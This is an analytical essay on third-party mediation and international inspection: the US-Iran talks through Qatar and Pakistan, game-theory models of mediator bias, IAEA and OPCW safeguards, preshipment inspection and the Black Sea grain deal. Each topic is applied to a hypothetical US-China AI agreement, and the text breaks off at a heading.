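The United States and Iran both asked Qatar for help in mid-May, though few people would have called it neutral. It hosts a large American air base, and Iran had just been attacking it. Qatar had refused to mediate while under fire, but the strikes had stopped by then. *High-wire diplomacy delivered US-Iran deal but hardest stage lies ahead, sources say* (Sayeed, Mills and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pakistani mediators spent weeks on competing drafts before a Qatari push helped to secure an interim deal.

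The mediators changed the terms as well as relaying them. Iran wanted to put off discussing its highly enriched uranium, but the mediators persuaded it to promise to dilute the stockpile in return for sanctions waivers and the gradual release of frozen assets. Iran's demand for at least $500 billion in reparations became $300 billion in pledged investment, though it was unclear who would provide it. On 11 June, while strikes kept Qatar's negotiators stuck on a runway in Tehran, the emir told Trump a deal was close, and Trump called off further strikes. Three days later Israel bombed Beirut, and the Qataris persuaded Iran not to retaliate. Most of these details come from anonymous Pakistani and regional officials and a diplomat, some of whom have an interest in making mediation look important.

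The US and Iran signed a memorandum on 17 June that immediately let Iran sell its oil freely, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The memorandum gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. They agreed on a roadmap at Bürgenstock, a Qatari-owned Swiss resort, according to Arab News' *Vance says US-Iran talks lay 'good foundation' for final peace deal* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Iran, US agree on roadmap to final deal within 60 days* (2026) adds that Pakistan and Qatar were to facilitate a unit to prevent clashes in Lebanon.

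The deal did not hold. In July American forces bombed Iran on successive nights for two weeks. The mediators then proposed that both sides return to the positions they held before 9 July, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Mideast diplomacy intensifies after US, Iran halt attacks*. Xinhua's *Iran says exchange of messages with US continues through mediators* (2026) reported that Iran accused Washington of violating every provision of the memorandum. By August two diplomatic efforts had paused the fighting but produced no lasting agreement, according to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026). APA's *Iran's FM* (2026) reported that messages were still passing through Qatar and Pakistan in late November.

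On 6 December, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *باكستان وقطر تنقّبان عن اتفاق سريع بين أمريكا وإيران* (2026) quoted Germany's foreign minister as saying that the United States and Iran were moving towards agreement on the main points. They still did not trust each other and disagreed over who should act first. Escrow solved that problem in the 1981 hostage deal, but hostages can be flown out in an afternoon and are easy to count. Diluting uranium takes much longer, and a navy can resume a blockade within days.

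### Why a friend's warning carries more weight

In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, tried to mediate between Britain and Argentina, which had seized the Falkland Islands. His envoy warned Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight, but Galtieri didn't believe it and the two countries went to war. In 1999 the Russians told Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin then persuaded him to accept a deal over Kosovo.

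Kydd attributes the difference to the mediators' loyalties. Haig sympathised with Britain, so he would have had reason to frighten Argentina even if Britain had been bluffing. Russia sympathised with Serbia, so it had no such reason. Kydd argues that even a neutral mediator has the same credibility problem as Haig. If it only wants to avoid war, it will tell each side that the other is ready to fight, whether or not that is true.

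A numerical example adapted from *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) makes this clearer. Two countries dispute a prize worth 100. The first proposes a split, and the second accepts or goes to war. The first has a 40% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost it 10. It doesn't know whether war would cost the second country 10 or 50, and considers these equally likely. A resolute opponent, with a cost of 10, would let the first country keep up to 50. A reluctant one, with a cost of 50, would let it keep up to 90. If the first country demands 90, it gets 90 half the time and a war worth 30 the other half, for an average of 60. Demanding 50 would avoid war but bring it only 50, so it demands 90 and runs a 50% risk of war.

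Now a mediator joins with its own evidence about the opponent, and this evidence is right three times out of four. If the first country trusts the mediator's reports, it will demand 90 when it hears "reluctant" and 50 when it hears "resolute", and the risk of war falls to one in eight.

A neutral mediator, however, would not report honestly. Even when its evidence points to a reluctant opponent, a demand for 90 has a one-in-four chance of starting a war. The mediator doesn't care who gets the prize, so it would always say "resolute", and the first country would learn to ignore it. A mediator that favours the first country loses something by telling this lie, because its friend settles for 50 when it could probably have had 90. If a war would reduce the mediator's payoff by 1, it will be honest as long as it values its friend getting the whole prize at between about 0.9 and 30. Above 30, it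 would encourage its friend to gamble even against a probably resolute opponent. A mediator therefore needs some bias to be useful, but not too much.

A government may welcome a mediator who favors its opponent. According to Kydd, NATO wanted Russia involved because only a friend of Serbia could convince Milosevic that NATO was serious. A bluffing government might also accept such a mediator, since refusing could make it look weak.

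### A go-between with nothing to add

Kydd assumes that the mediator already has some evidence about how resolute each side is. Fey and Ramsay ask what happens if the mediator knows only what the two sides choose to tell it. In the example, a reluctant opponent would tell the mediator that it was resolute, because being believed would raise its share from 10 to 50. The opponent will therefore lie to any mediator that can persuade the first country. It has no reason to lie to a mediator that nobody believes, but that mediator can't convince the first country even when passing on the truth.

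Fey and Ramsay prove that this holds regardless of the mediator's bias or how many trips it makes, as long as either side can refuse a settlement and fight. Their proof covers disputes in which each side is unsure of the other's costs, resolve or desire for what is in dispute. A mediator can still help if it has information of its own. In 1990, for example, the American envoy Robert Gates used US intelligence and war-gaming to show India and Pakistan that neither would gain from a war.

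They also re-examined data on 688 disputes between states, which an earlier analysis had used to show that mediation helps settle disputes peacefully. When they separated carrying messages from other kinds of mediation, they found that a messenger without outside information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that messengers have no effect.

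However, the theory compares mediation with direct talks, and Iran and the United States were not talking directly in 1980. It also leaves out political cover and escrow, two of Algeria's main contributions.

### When vagueness helps

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about mediators who know only what the rivals tell them. In its model, the rivals are unsure of each other's strength. This changes the problem because a rival's strength, unlike its reluctance to fight, affects what a country can expect from fighting. The mediator hears each side's report in confidence and then recommends a split, which either side may reject.

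In an invented example, two countries dispute a prize worth 100, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak. War destroys a fifth of the prize. Evenly matched countries can expect 40 each from fighting, but when a strong country fights a weak one, the strong one can expect 64 and the weak one 16. A strong country that knows its rival is weak will accept no less than 64, so a weak country is tempted to claim that it is strong. The mediator can discourage this only by letting the talks collapse fairly often when both claim to be strong, so that a bluffer risks fighting a strong rival and ending up with 16.

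If the mediator tells each side what the other reported, the talks have to collapse in 82% of the cases in which both claim to be strong, or countries will bluff. The overall risk of war is then about 21%. Suppose instead that the mediator, without explaining why, proposes an even split in 31% of the cases in which one side is strong and the other weak. A strong country offered an even split can't tell whether its rival is weak, in which case it should fight, or strong, in which case it should accept. With these numbers there is a 58% chance that the rival is strong, just enough to make accepting worthwhile. Claiming to be strong now gains a country less, so the talks need to collapse in only 57% of the cases in which both sides claim strength, and the risk of war falls to about 14%.

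In an earlier version of the paper, Hörner and colleagues explain that the mediator improves on direct talks by not always revealing to a player that its opponent is weak. They find that an arbitrator who could enforce a settlement would do no better than a mediator whose recommendations either side can reject. They emphasise that the mediator's advantage over direct talks depends on keeping each side's report confidential, because simple direct talks reveal it to the other side.

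### Vouching for a rival

A rival may also wonder whether the other side will keep its word. In *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006), Kydd finds that a mediator biased towards one side cannot help much with this, at least in a single round of talks, because it might call that side trustworthy to let it exploit the other. A mediator that cares only about cooperation will call everybody trustworthy. Rivals can believe a mediator that has a stake in the issue, holds a moderate position on it and is not too averse to conflict. Such a mediator would presumably dislike seeing either side exploit the other. A wish to keep a reputation for honesty can make up for a limited amount of bias or indifference.

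Kydd's two results are compatible because they concern different messages. A mediator who favors your side is best placed to warn you that your opponent will fight, but a neutral one is better placed to tell you that your opponent will not cheat.

### What past mediations can show

Comparing the success rates of biased and neutral mediators would be misleading, because they may take on different disputes. Suppose both kinds settle 60% of easy disputes and 20% of hard ones. If 80% of the biased mediators' cases are hard, they will settle 28% overall. If only 30% of the neutral mediators' cases are hard, they will settle 48%, even though they are no more skilled.

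Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are the least likely to step in. This depends on the claim that biased mediators are relatively ineffective. A state with a stake in the outcome would plausibly be more eager to get involved. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* adds that mediators tend to get the cases that the two sides could not settle alone, which makes mediation look less useful than it is.

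Other research is more favorable to biased mediators. In the model in *Biased Mediation*, the two sides accept a mediator if its bias is not too strong, and it can then be as effective as a neutral one. Carnevale and Choi, in *Culture in the Mediation of International Disputes*, draw on laboratory studies to argue that a mediator closer to one side can succeed, especially if it behaves even-handedly. Laboratory studies avoid the problem of mediators choosing their cases, but the participants have much less at stake than governments do.

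Bias may also matter less than who proposes the mediation. *Dispute or Mediator?* finds that mediation is more likely to fail when an outsider starts it than when the warring parties propose it. This might be another selection effect, because parties that ask for a mediator are probably already inclined to settle. Still, the finding fits Algeria in 1980 and Qatar in May 2026, which were each asked to mediate by both sides.

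A mediator does not have to be neutral. Algeria and Qatar both brokered deals without being neutral, although Qatar's soon broke down. The evidence does not settle whether neutral mediators do better on average. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues suggest in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that mediators can be credible for other reasons. They argue, for example, that a democracy risks more by deceiving the parties, because its press is more likely to find out.

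### A mediator who knows less about AI

A mediator between Washington and Beijing would probably know less about advanced AI than either government, and much less than the companies that build it. This would hardly matter for some jobs, such as hosting a meeting or holding a deposit, which take no knowledge of machine learning. Drafting a single text takes only a little, and might have been useful in September, when the two governments announced the incident channel in different words. If a mediator had issued one declaration for both to adhere to, as Algeria did, the governments would have had to choose between "AI" and "super intelligence".

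A mediator that tried to tell one government what the other would accept would be in a weaker position. Fey and Ramsay's result suggests that it would add little to direct talks unless it had evidence of its own, and the United States and China are already talking directly. Kydd's 2003 model suggests using two mediators, one friendly to each side, because each government might believe its own friend about the other's limits. Beijing, for example, might believe a friend who told it that Washington would walk away from a deal without inspections. Turkey and the United Nations jointly mediated the Black Sea grain deal in 2022, though not as friends of opposing sides.

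In AI talks, though, the harder question is likely to be whether the other side will keep its promises. Kydd's 2006 article favours a mediator for this whose preferences lie between the two sides' and who has a stake in the outcome. A country that depends on both American and Chinese AI, and would suffer if either side cheated, might qualify. It would still need evidence before it could vouch for either side, so it would depend on a verifier.

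The mediator in Hörner and colleagues' model needs discretion more than expertise. Each government could tell the mediator in confidence how much access to its data centres it would allow and how much it would need to the other's. The mediator could then propose terms, or say that the two positions did not overlap, without revealing either government's answers. But it would have to understand its own proposals. A compute threshold halfway between two offers might look fair but cover most of one country's training runs and hardly any of the other's. The government with few runs covered would have no reason to point this out.

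Algeria dealt with a similar problem by putting the governor of its central bank on its team, because much of the dispute was about banking. A mediator for an AI agreement could hire engineers, but many of the best have worked for American or Chinese companies, and both governments would want to know which ones. Engineers from the two sides could instead test each proposal together in front of the mediator, so that each team could point out the loopholes that favoured the other.

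Escrow would be harder to reproduce in an AI agreement. A third party could hold money, but it could not usefully hold a model's weights, because the depositor could keep a copy. A promise to stay below a compute threshold is also ongoing, so no single event, like the hostages leaving Iran, could trigger the release of the money. The Security Account is a closer model, since it stayed open for years, paid out when a tribunal ruled against Iran and relied on Iran to refill it. The account's problems after 1992 suggest that an AI version would need a larger deposit at the start.

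The two governments may not yet know what an AI agreement would be worth to them. In *Shuttle Diplomacy*, Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024) model a mediator who meets each side privately and repeatedly, helping it work out the value of a settlement as the terms develop. In their model this always leads to an efficient settlement, which a single round of mediation cannot guarantee. A mediator without technical knowledge could do some of this by asking each government what it would do if the other's declarations proved false, or how much secrecy it would give up for an earlier warning.

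## How do international inspectorates detect cheating?

Two permanent bodies do most of the outside inspection that a mediator or a rival might rely on. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that its members have destroyed their chemical weapons and aren't making new ones. Both start from a government's own declaration. They are good at finding false entries in it but much worse at finding what the government left out.

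### A ledger for nuclear material

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that have no nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, the IAEA's inspection system, on all their nuclear material. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, a government must list this material within 30 days of the end of the month in which its safeguards agreement takes effect. It must also describe the design of each plant. Inspectors use the description to work out where material could leave, and visit to check that the plant matches it.

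After that, the system works like bookkeeping. The IAEA and the government divide the nuclear industry into areas and keep an account for each one. Operators measure what comes in and goes out, and from time to time they stop and measure what is there. For each area:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

In a store of sealed cans, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material should be zero. In a plant that dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium, it almost never is, because some material sticks to the pipes and every measurement has a small error. Inspectors have to judge whether a shortfall is larger than error could explain.

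Cheating is hard to detect at a big plant. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and the typical error in its annual balance is 1%, or 80 kg. If inspectors investigate only when more than 160 kg seems to be missing, they will raise a false alarm about 2.3% of the time. A government that took 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm only to 2.9%. Even if it took 160 kg, it would have a 50% chance of avoiding an alarm.

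The IAEA therefore uses seals and monitoring equipment as well as the accounts. Inspectors close containers with seals that show tampering, some of which log every opening electronically. They also install cameras and radiation detectors, which in some countries send their data straight to Vienna. When a seal is broken, inspectors know which container to measure again, though the cause may be a careless worker rather than theft.

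Inspectors then visit, normally with at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere, though they can make some visits unannounced. On a routine inspection they see the records and certain agreed points in the plant. They sometimes inspect several plants at once, because operators could otherwise move material between plants and have the IAEA count it twice.

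In one arrangement for nuclear fuel factories, the operator records what it receives and ships in a secure electronic mailbox, often daily, and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates. The operator therefore has to commit to its figures before it knows whether anyone will check them.

### Eight kilograms and one month

To plan this work, the IAEA needs to know how much missing material matters and how quickly it has to notice the loss. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which a government might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The "conversion time" is how long a government would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The table gives both, together with the detection goals in the IAEA's 2001 glossary.

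| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days for metal, 1–3 weeks for compounds | 1 month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3–12 months | 1 year |

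The 2001 glossary explains that detection time should roughly match conversion time, but the one-month detection goal is longer than the conversion time for metal. A government that diverted 25 kg of uranium-235 as metal could finish the weapon parts about three weeks before the IAEA's target date for detecting the diversion. The goal is still in use, and IAEA (2025) mentions a letter in which Iran was reminded of it in July 2025. Inspectors also need access to meet the goal. According to IAEA (2026), they stopped all field work in Iran in February 2026 because of the war, and had managed one routine inspection by early June.

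### Checking 200 cans out of 1,000

Inspectors can count a store's cans quickly, but measuring the contents takes much longer, so they measure a random sample. Suppose a store has 1,000 cans with 0.8 kg of plutonium in each. A government that wants 8 kg has to empty ten cans and put something else inside. Inspectors measure 200. Each falsified can has an 80% chance of escaping the sample, and the cheat succeeds only if all ten escape. The chance of that is about 0.8^10, or 11%, so the inspectors have an 89% chance of catching it. In general, if there are N items, of which r are false, and inspectors check n of them:

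chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^r

The IAEA uses the same relationship in reverse, starting with a chosen probability of detection and calculating how many items to check. Its glossary gives three common probabilities, 20%, 50% and 90%, which would require 23, 67 and 206 measurements in this store.

The chance of detection depends heavily on how many items the government has to falsify. If each can contained 8 kg, the government would need to empty only one, and 200 measurements would detect this only 20% of the time.

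A patient government could instead skim 1% from every can, which would again yield 8 kg. Every can inspectors checked would then be short, but a quick radiation measurement probably couldn't detect a 1% shortfall. So inspectors check many cans roughly and send small samples from a few of them for precise laboratory analysis.

### The sites that nobody declared

The formula covers only the cans on the list. If a government makes plutonium in a secret reactor, measuring all 1,000 declared cans would give inspectors no chance of detecting it. The accounts may not reveal it either, because full accounting starts only once uranium is pure enough to make fuel or to enrich. A country with its own mines could therefore supply a secret plant without falsifying its accounts.

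Iraq hid most of its nuclear weapons programme from international inspectors in the 1980s. It was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, to check the declared reactor fuel. In November 1990 they found all the fuel in place. But Iraq was also enriching uranium with giant electromagnets, a method the United States had given up in the 1940s, and some of this work took place in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

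After Iraq lost the Gulf War in early 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers there. That June a team chased a convoy of lorries and photographed the magnets on board while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Inspectors later learned that Iraq had also planned to take the highly enriched uranium out of its declared fuel and make one bomb within months, between inspections. The war ended this plan, and it's far from clear that the inspectors would have stopped it.

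After Iraq, the IAEA had to start checking whether declarations were complete, as well as whether they were correct. It began a reform programme in 1993, and in 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that countries can add to their existing safeguards. The protocol requires governments to declare much more, including their uranium mines and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit other places with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site for another check. A government can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, but it can't use this to stop inspectors from settling their question. The protocol doesn't allow inspectors to routinely check all of the extra information.

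Environmental sampling became a regular tool at the same time. Inspectors wipe a surface with ultra-clean cotton, and a laboratory looks for particles of uranium or plutonium about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The inspectors work in pairs so that only one of them touches the cloth, and they first wipe their hands and clothes to check for particles from their last job.

In 1992 North Korea said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but traces in samples taken there indicated that it had done so several times. The IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared waste sites, and North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

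Finding a secret site depends on knowing where to look. Suppose it is in one of 500 plausible buildings and inspectors can visit ten a year. If they choose at random, they have a 2% chance of finding it that year. If analysts can use satellite pictures and trade records to narrow the list to 20, the chance rises to 50%. Ten times as many inspectors choosing at random would have only a 20% chance.

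The wider powers don't apply everywhere. The IAEA reported that 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in mid-2025, but 144 had the Additional Protocol in force at the end of that year. Some states with very little nuclear material still have an old exemption that limits inspections so much that the agency can no longer draw any conclusion about those states.

The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, have a much lighter obligation. Each gives the IAEA a list of facilities open to inspection, and the agency chooses which to inspect. The IAEA has therefore never had to establish whether the United States' or China's declaration was complete.

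### Chemical weapons and chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, applies the same rules to all its members, including the United States and China. Members declare any chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. The convention lists these chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 is for toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ink and mustard gas. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used in bulk to make plastics.

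Destroying declared weapons has been the OPCW's greatest success. Members declared 72,304 tonnes, according to the World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA, 2025). Inspectors watched the destruction, which ended in Kentucky in July 2023, 16 years after the original deadline. Undeclared chemical weapons may remain. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, and the following March a nerve agent it had never declared poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Russia denies responsibility.

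The OPCW's inspections of industry have no end date. It had cut them back, but its members have agreed to return to 241 a year in 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*. Around 5,000 plants are open to inspection. If inspectors chose among them at random, a given plant would have about a 5% chance of a visit each year and about a 39% chance of at least one in ten years. In practice, inspectors visit the riskiest plants more often, so ordinary plants get fewer visits than this.

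A plant's owner has trade secrets to protect, so inspectors check records and equipment against the declaration and leave the rest alone. If they take a sample, the inspected country can keep part of it. When samples have to leave the site, at least two OPCW-designated laboratories analyse them separately. The laboratories also receive clean samples and samples that the OPCW has spiked, without knowing which is which. They have to pass regular tests to keep their designation.

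Splitting each sample between two laboratories makes a positive result much harder to dismiss. If each laboratory gave a false positive once in 100 tests, and they worked independently, both would give one on the same sample only once in 10,000 tests.

Trapp (2019), who helped develop the OPCW's inspection procedures, writes in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the inspection system depends on staff who take no instructions from governments, legal immunity for inspectors, and methods that are scientifically sound and work in the field. Trapp adds that OPCW staff only establish facts. A council of member governments decides how to respond.

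### The inspection that no state has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with undeclared sites mainly through challenge inspections. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory at short notice. The accused country can't refuse. Most treaties need a majority vote to act against a suspect, but a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's council (31 of 41 members) vote to stop it.

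No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for one. According to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020), a Syrian government helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on Douma in April 2018, killing about 43 people. Nobody requested a challenge inspection then either, although OPCW investigators visited the town under a separate arrangement.

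Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that states don't use their right to demand an inspection when the suspect has a powerful ally, as Syria had in Russia. Another reason is that an inspection can easily backfire on the accuser. Suppose a government is 70% sure that a rival has a secret weapons plant, and an inspection would find the evidence half the time if the plant existed. There is then a 65% chance that the inspectors will find nothing. The accuser should still think its rival is more likely guilty than not (54%), but the rival can now cite a clean report from an international body.

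Andersson Sundén and colleagues want an AI inspectorate to avoid this problem by having unusual computing activity trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This is a good idea, but the trigger would then be hard to set. If it misfired at 1% of 1,000 honest data centres each month, inspectors would make ten pointless visits a month, and each government would have a reason to argue for a less sensitive trigger.

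### Syria's missing bombs

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to respond with force. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which left the country by mid-2014. OPCW staff soon found discrepancies in the declaration. Samples contained traces of chemicals that Syria had not declared, and its officials kept changing their account. The members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but the inspectors could not find the missing weapons.

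Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new government cooperated with inspectors. In May 2026 inspectors found undeclared chemical weapons, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria, including type used in notorious Ghouta* (2026). The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

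The OPCW's head said that Syria added 42 aerial bombs to its declaration and that inspectors verified their destruction in August, according to a Syrian state news agency report (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026). *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (Al-Monitor, 2026) also reported the destruction, the first in Syria since 2014. In early November, inspectors found what they believe is equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

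In Syria, chemists working from samples and interviews correctly concluded that a hostile government was lying, and they kept the question open for a decade. But the bombs came to light only after a revolution, and in the meantime Syria went on using chemical weapons. An AI inspectorate might similarly be able to show that a country's records of chip use were inconsistent without ever finding the secret data centre.

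### Staff and money

The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites in 2024, an average of a little over two per site. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors among roughly 500 staff, and an annual budget of roughly €80 million. The IAEA spends about twice that on safeguards. These are small sums for governments, but members resist increases, and unexpected jobs have to compete with routine ones. Canada (2025) told the other OPCW members that the work in Syria would need more money than the budget provided. It also said that a few countries had paid most of the cost of past destruction campaigns, and that this could not happen again.

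An AI inspectorate would have to pay its staff more than the IAEA or OPCW does. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put an inspector's pay at those agencies at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A hundred engineers at $1 million each would cost about as much as the whole OPCW. The OPCW also limits most of its staff to seven years' service, so it loses experienced people. An AI inspectorate would be unwise to copy that rule because it would already struggle to keep staff.

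### What would work in a data centre

Some of these methods would work better on AI chips than on plutonium, because chips can be counted individually and don't leave residue in pipes. Suppose a government declared a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them elsewhere. If every chip had an identity that was hard to fake, inspectors who asked to see 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Seals and cameras could show whether anyone had moved chips between visits.

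The mailbox method should also work for AI computing. An operator could deposit a sealed record of each day's computing jobs, and inspectors could open the records for a few days chosen at random and check them against the machines. The operator would have to decide whether to lie before knowing which days the inspectors would choose.

Blind testing by two laboratories could help inspectors judge logs or test results. It would be much harder to use on the models themselves, because a country that handed over the weights would give away its model, which, unlike a soil sample, is valuable.

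Physics also helps nuclear inspectors in ways it would not help AI inspectors. Uranium leaves particles that inspectors can pick up with a cotton cloth years later, but a forbidden training run leaves its traces mainly in logs, which an operator can delete. And 8 kg of plutonium will be as dangerous in 20 years as it is today, whereas developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed halved every year, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 3 × 10^24 within five years to catch equally capable models. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI inspection rules to need continuous revision, while the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely hold.

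Monthly inspections would have at least three chances to catch a training run that lasts four months. But stolen or hidden weights are ready to use as soon as someone has copied them. The Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable for challenge inspections would be too slow to catch them. The host can keep inspectors outside the inner perimeter for up to 108 hours after they land, which is long enough to move a model and wipe the logs.

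Managed access would also need to be rethought for AI. In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and limit chemical analysis to the substances on the convention's lists. These protections are sensible at a chemical plant, where the computers are incidental, but inspectors at a data centre would be there to examine the computers. Limiting the analysis is the more promising idea, because an instrument that reports only listed chemicals is a kind of information barrier. An AI version would have to report only whether a computing job broke the rules, and nobody has yet agreed on what the list of forbidden jobs would contain.

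The OPCW already inspects civilian plants that make phosgene and thiodiglycol, which also have military uses. The mixture of civilian and military uses, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues see as a special difficulty with AI chips, is therefore a less decisive difference than it may seem. OPCW inspectors can ask how much a plant made and who bought it. At a data centre, inspectors would have to ask what the chips computed and for whom, and the answer is often a company's most valuable secret.

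The United States has been wary even of chemical inspections. When it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, the Senate insisted that no sample from American territory could go to a foreign laboratory. The following year Congress allowed the president to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. Lawmakers would presumably want at least as much protection for leading American AI companies, and China would want the same for its own.

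## What do outside inspectors do in trade?

The IAEA and the OPCW answer to their member states as a group. In trade, most outside inspectors work for private companies, so it matters a great deal who chooses the company and who pays it.

### Checking goods before they sail

Suppose an importer buys 1,000 generators abroad for $1,000 each and tells customs officers at home that they cost $600. At a tariff of 20%, the government loses $80,000, and if the importer has bribed the officers, it may never find out. Many developing countries have therefore hired foreign companies to check goods in the exporting country before shipment, which is called preshipment inspection. SGS of Geneva and Bureau Veritas of Paris are two of the best-known inspection companies. Governments mainly want to protect their customs revenue (*WTO Analytical Index*). Private importers and state-owned businesses hire the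 same kind of company to make sure that goods match the contract (*Preshipment inspection*).

The inspectors check the quality, quantity and price of the goods, and the customs category that determines the tariff. They check the price against what similar goods from the same country sold for at about the same time. If they find nothing wrong, their company issues a Clean Report of Findings, which the importer typically needs to get the goods through customs. In the example, the report would value the generators at $1,000 each, and customs would charge the full duty.

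Exporters worried about delays and their business secrets, and the WTO's *Agreement on Preshipment Inspection* deals with both. The inspection company has five working days after an inspection to issue its report or explain in writing why it won't. It may not ask about secret manufacturing processes, internal pricing or profits. It may pass confidential information only to the government that hired it, and only as much as customs or payment procedures normally require.

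An exporter who disagrees with the inspectors can complain to the inspection company and, two working days later, take the dispute to a panel of three. The company picks one member from a list nominated by the inspection industry, the exporter picks another from the exporters' list, and an independent trade expert chairs the panel. The panel has eight working days to make a decision, which binds both sides. The body that appoints the panels dates from 1996, and the *WTO Analytical Index* records only two disputes settled through it. That could mean that inspectors rarely give cause for complaint, or that most exporters would rather accept a bad report than fight it.

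The agreement does not say who pays. Usually the importing government does, often at around 1% of the value of the goods, though some governments pass the cost on to importers. For the generators, the fee would be about $10,000, well below the $80,000 recovered. The inspection company also has a reason to be strict, because the government that hires it wants the revenue and the exporter has no say in the choice. A corrupt official could still award the contract in exchange for a bribe. The practice continues on a modest scale. Cambodia and Pakistan recently described their systems to a WTO committee, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Customs Valuation Committee Discusses Preshipment Inspection Issues*.

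### Grain through a war zone

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 stopped commercial shipping from Ukraine's Black Sea ports. The United Nations and Turkey brokered a deal to restart it, which Russia and Ukraine signed in Istanbul on 22 July. They signed separate copies, much as the United States and Iran had separately accepted Algeria's declaration in 1981. Merchant ships could then use a safe corridor to and from three Ukrainian ports, and Russia could check that they were not bringing in weapons.

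A centre in Istanbul ran the Black Sea Grain Initiative with staff from Russia, Ukraine, Turkey and the UN. Joint teams inspected every ship both on its way in and on its way out, according to the United Nations' *Joint Coordination Centre for the Black Sea Grain Initiative*. Russians and Ukrainians could look into the same hold, so neither government had to take the UN's word for what was in it.

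In just under a year, ships made 1,003 voyages from the three ports and carried 32.8 million tonnes of grain and other food to 45 countries, according to the United Nations (2023). In October 2022 Russia suspended its participation in the scheme after an attack on its fleet at Sevastopol. Turkish and UN teams inspected dozens of waiting ships without the Russians, who came back within days.

Inspections slowed the following spring. The teams completed 5.6 a day in March 2023, 3.1 in May and 0.8 in the first half of July. The average inspection also grew longer, from 2 hours 12 minutes in February to 4 hours 12 minutes in July, but this explains only part of the fall. Had the teams worked as many hours a day in July as in February, they would still have completed about 2.8 inspections a day. Many inspections never started. There were none from 1 to 4 June because the sides could not agree,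 according to Interfax's *Almost 32 mln tonnes of food exported from Ukraine*. New ships needed approval from all sides, and none received it after 27 June. Ukraine blamed Russia for the delays. Exports fell from a peak of 4.2 million tonnes in October 2022 to 1.3 million in May 2023.

On 17 July Russia refused to renew the deal, complaining that it had not received the promised help with its own food and fertiliser exports. By then only one ship was still using the corridor.

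Joint inspection makes findings hard to dispute, but either side can stop the work by going slow or staying away. Russia was therefore able to bring down the Black Sea grain deal without accusing anyone of smuggling. A rule that inspections go ahead with whoever turns up would help, and Turkish and UN teams showed that this was possible in October 2022, when they carried on without Russia. But the inspectors could not have protected the ships from a Russian attack. Ukraine later opened its own corridor along the Romanian and Bulgarian coasts, relying for protection on the missiles and drones that had driven back the Russian fleet.

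### Oil-for-Food

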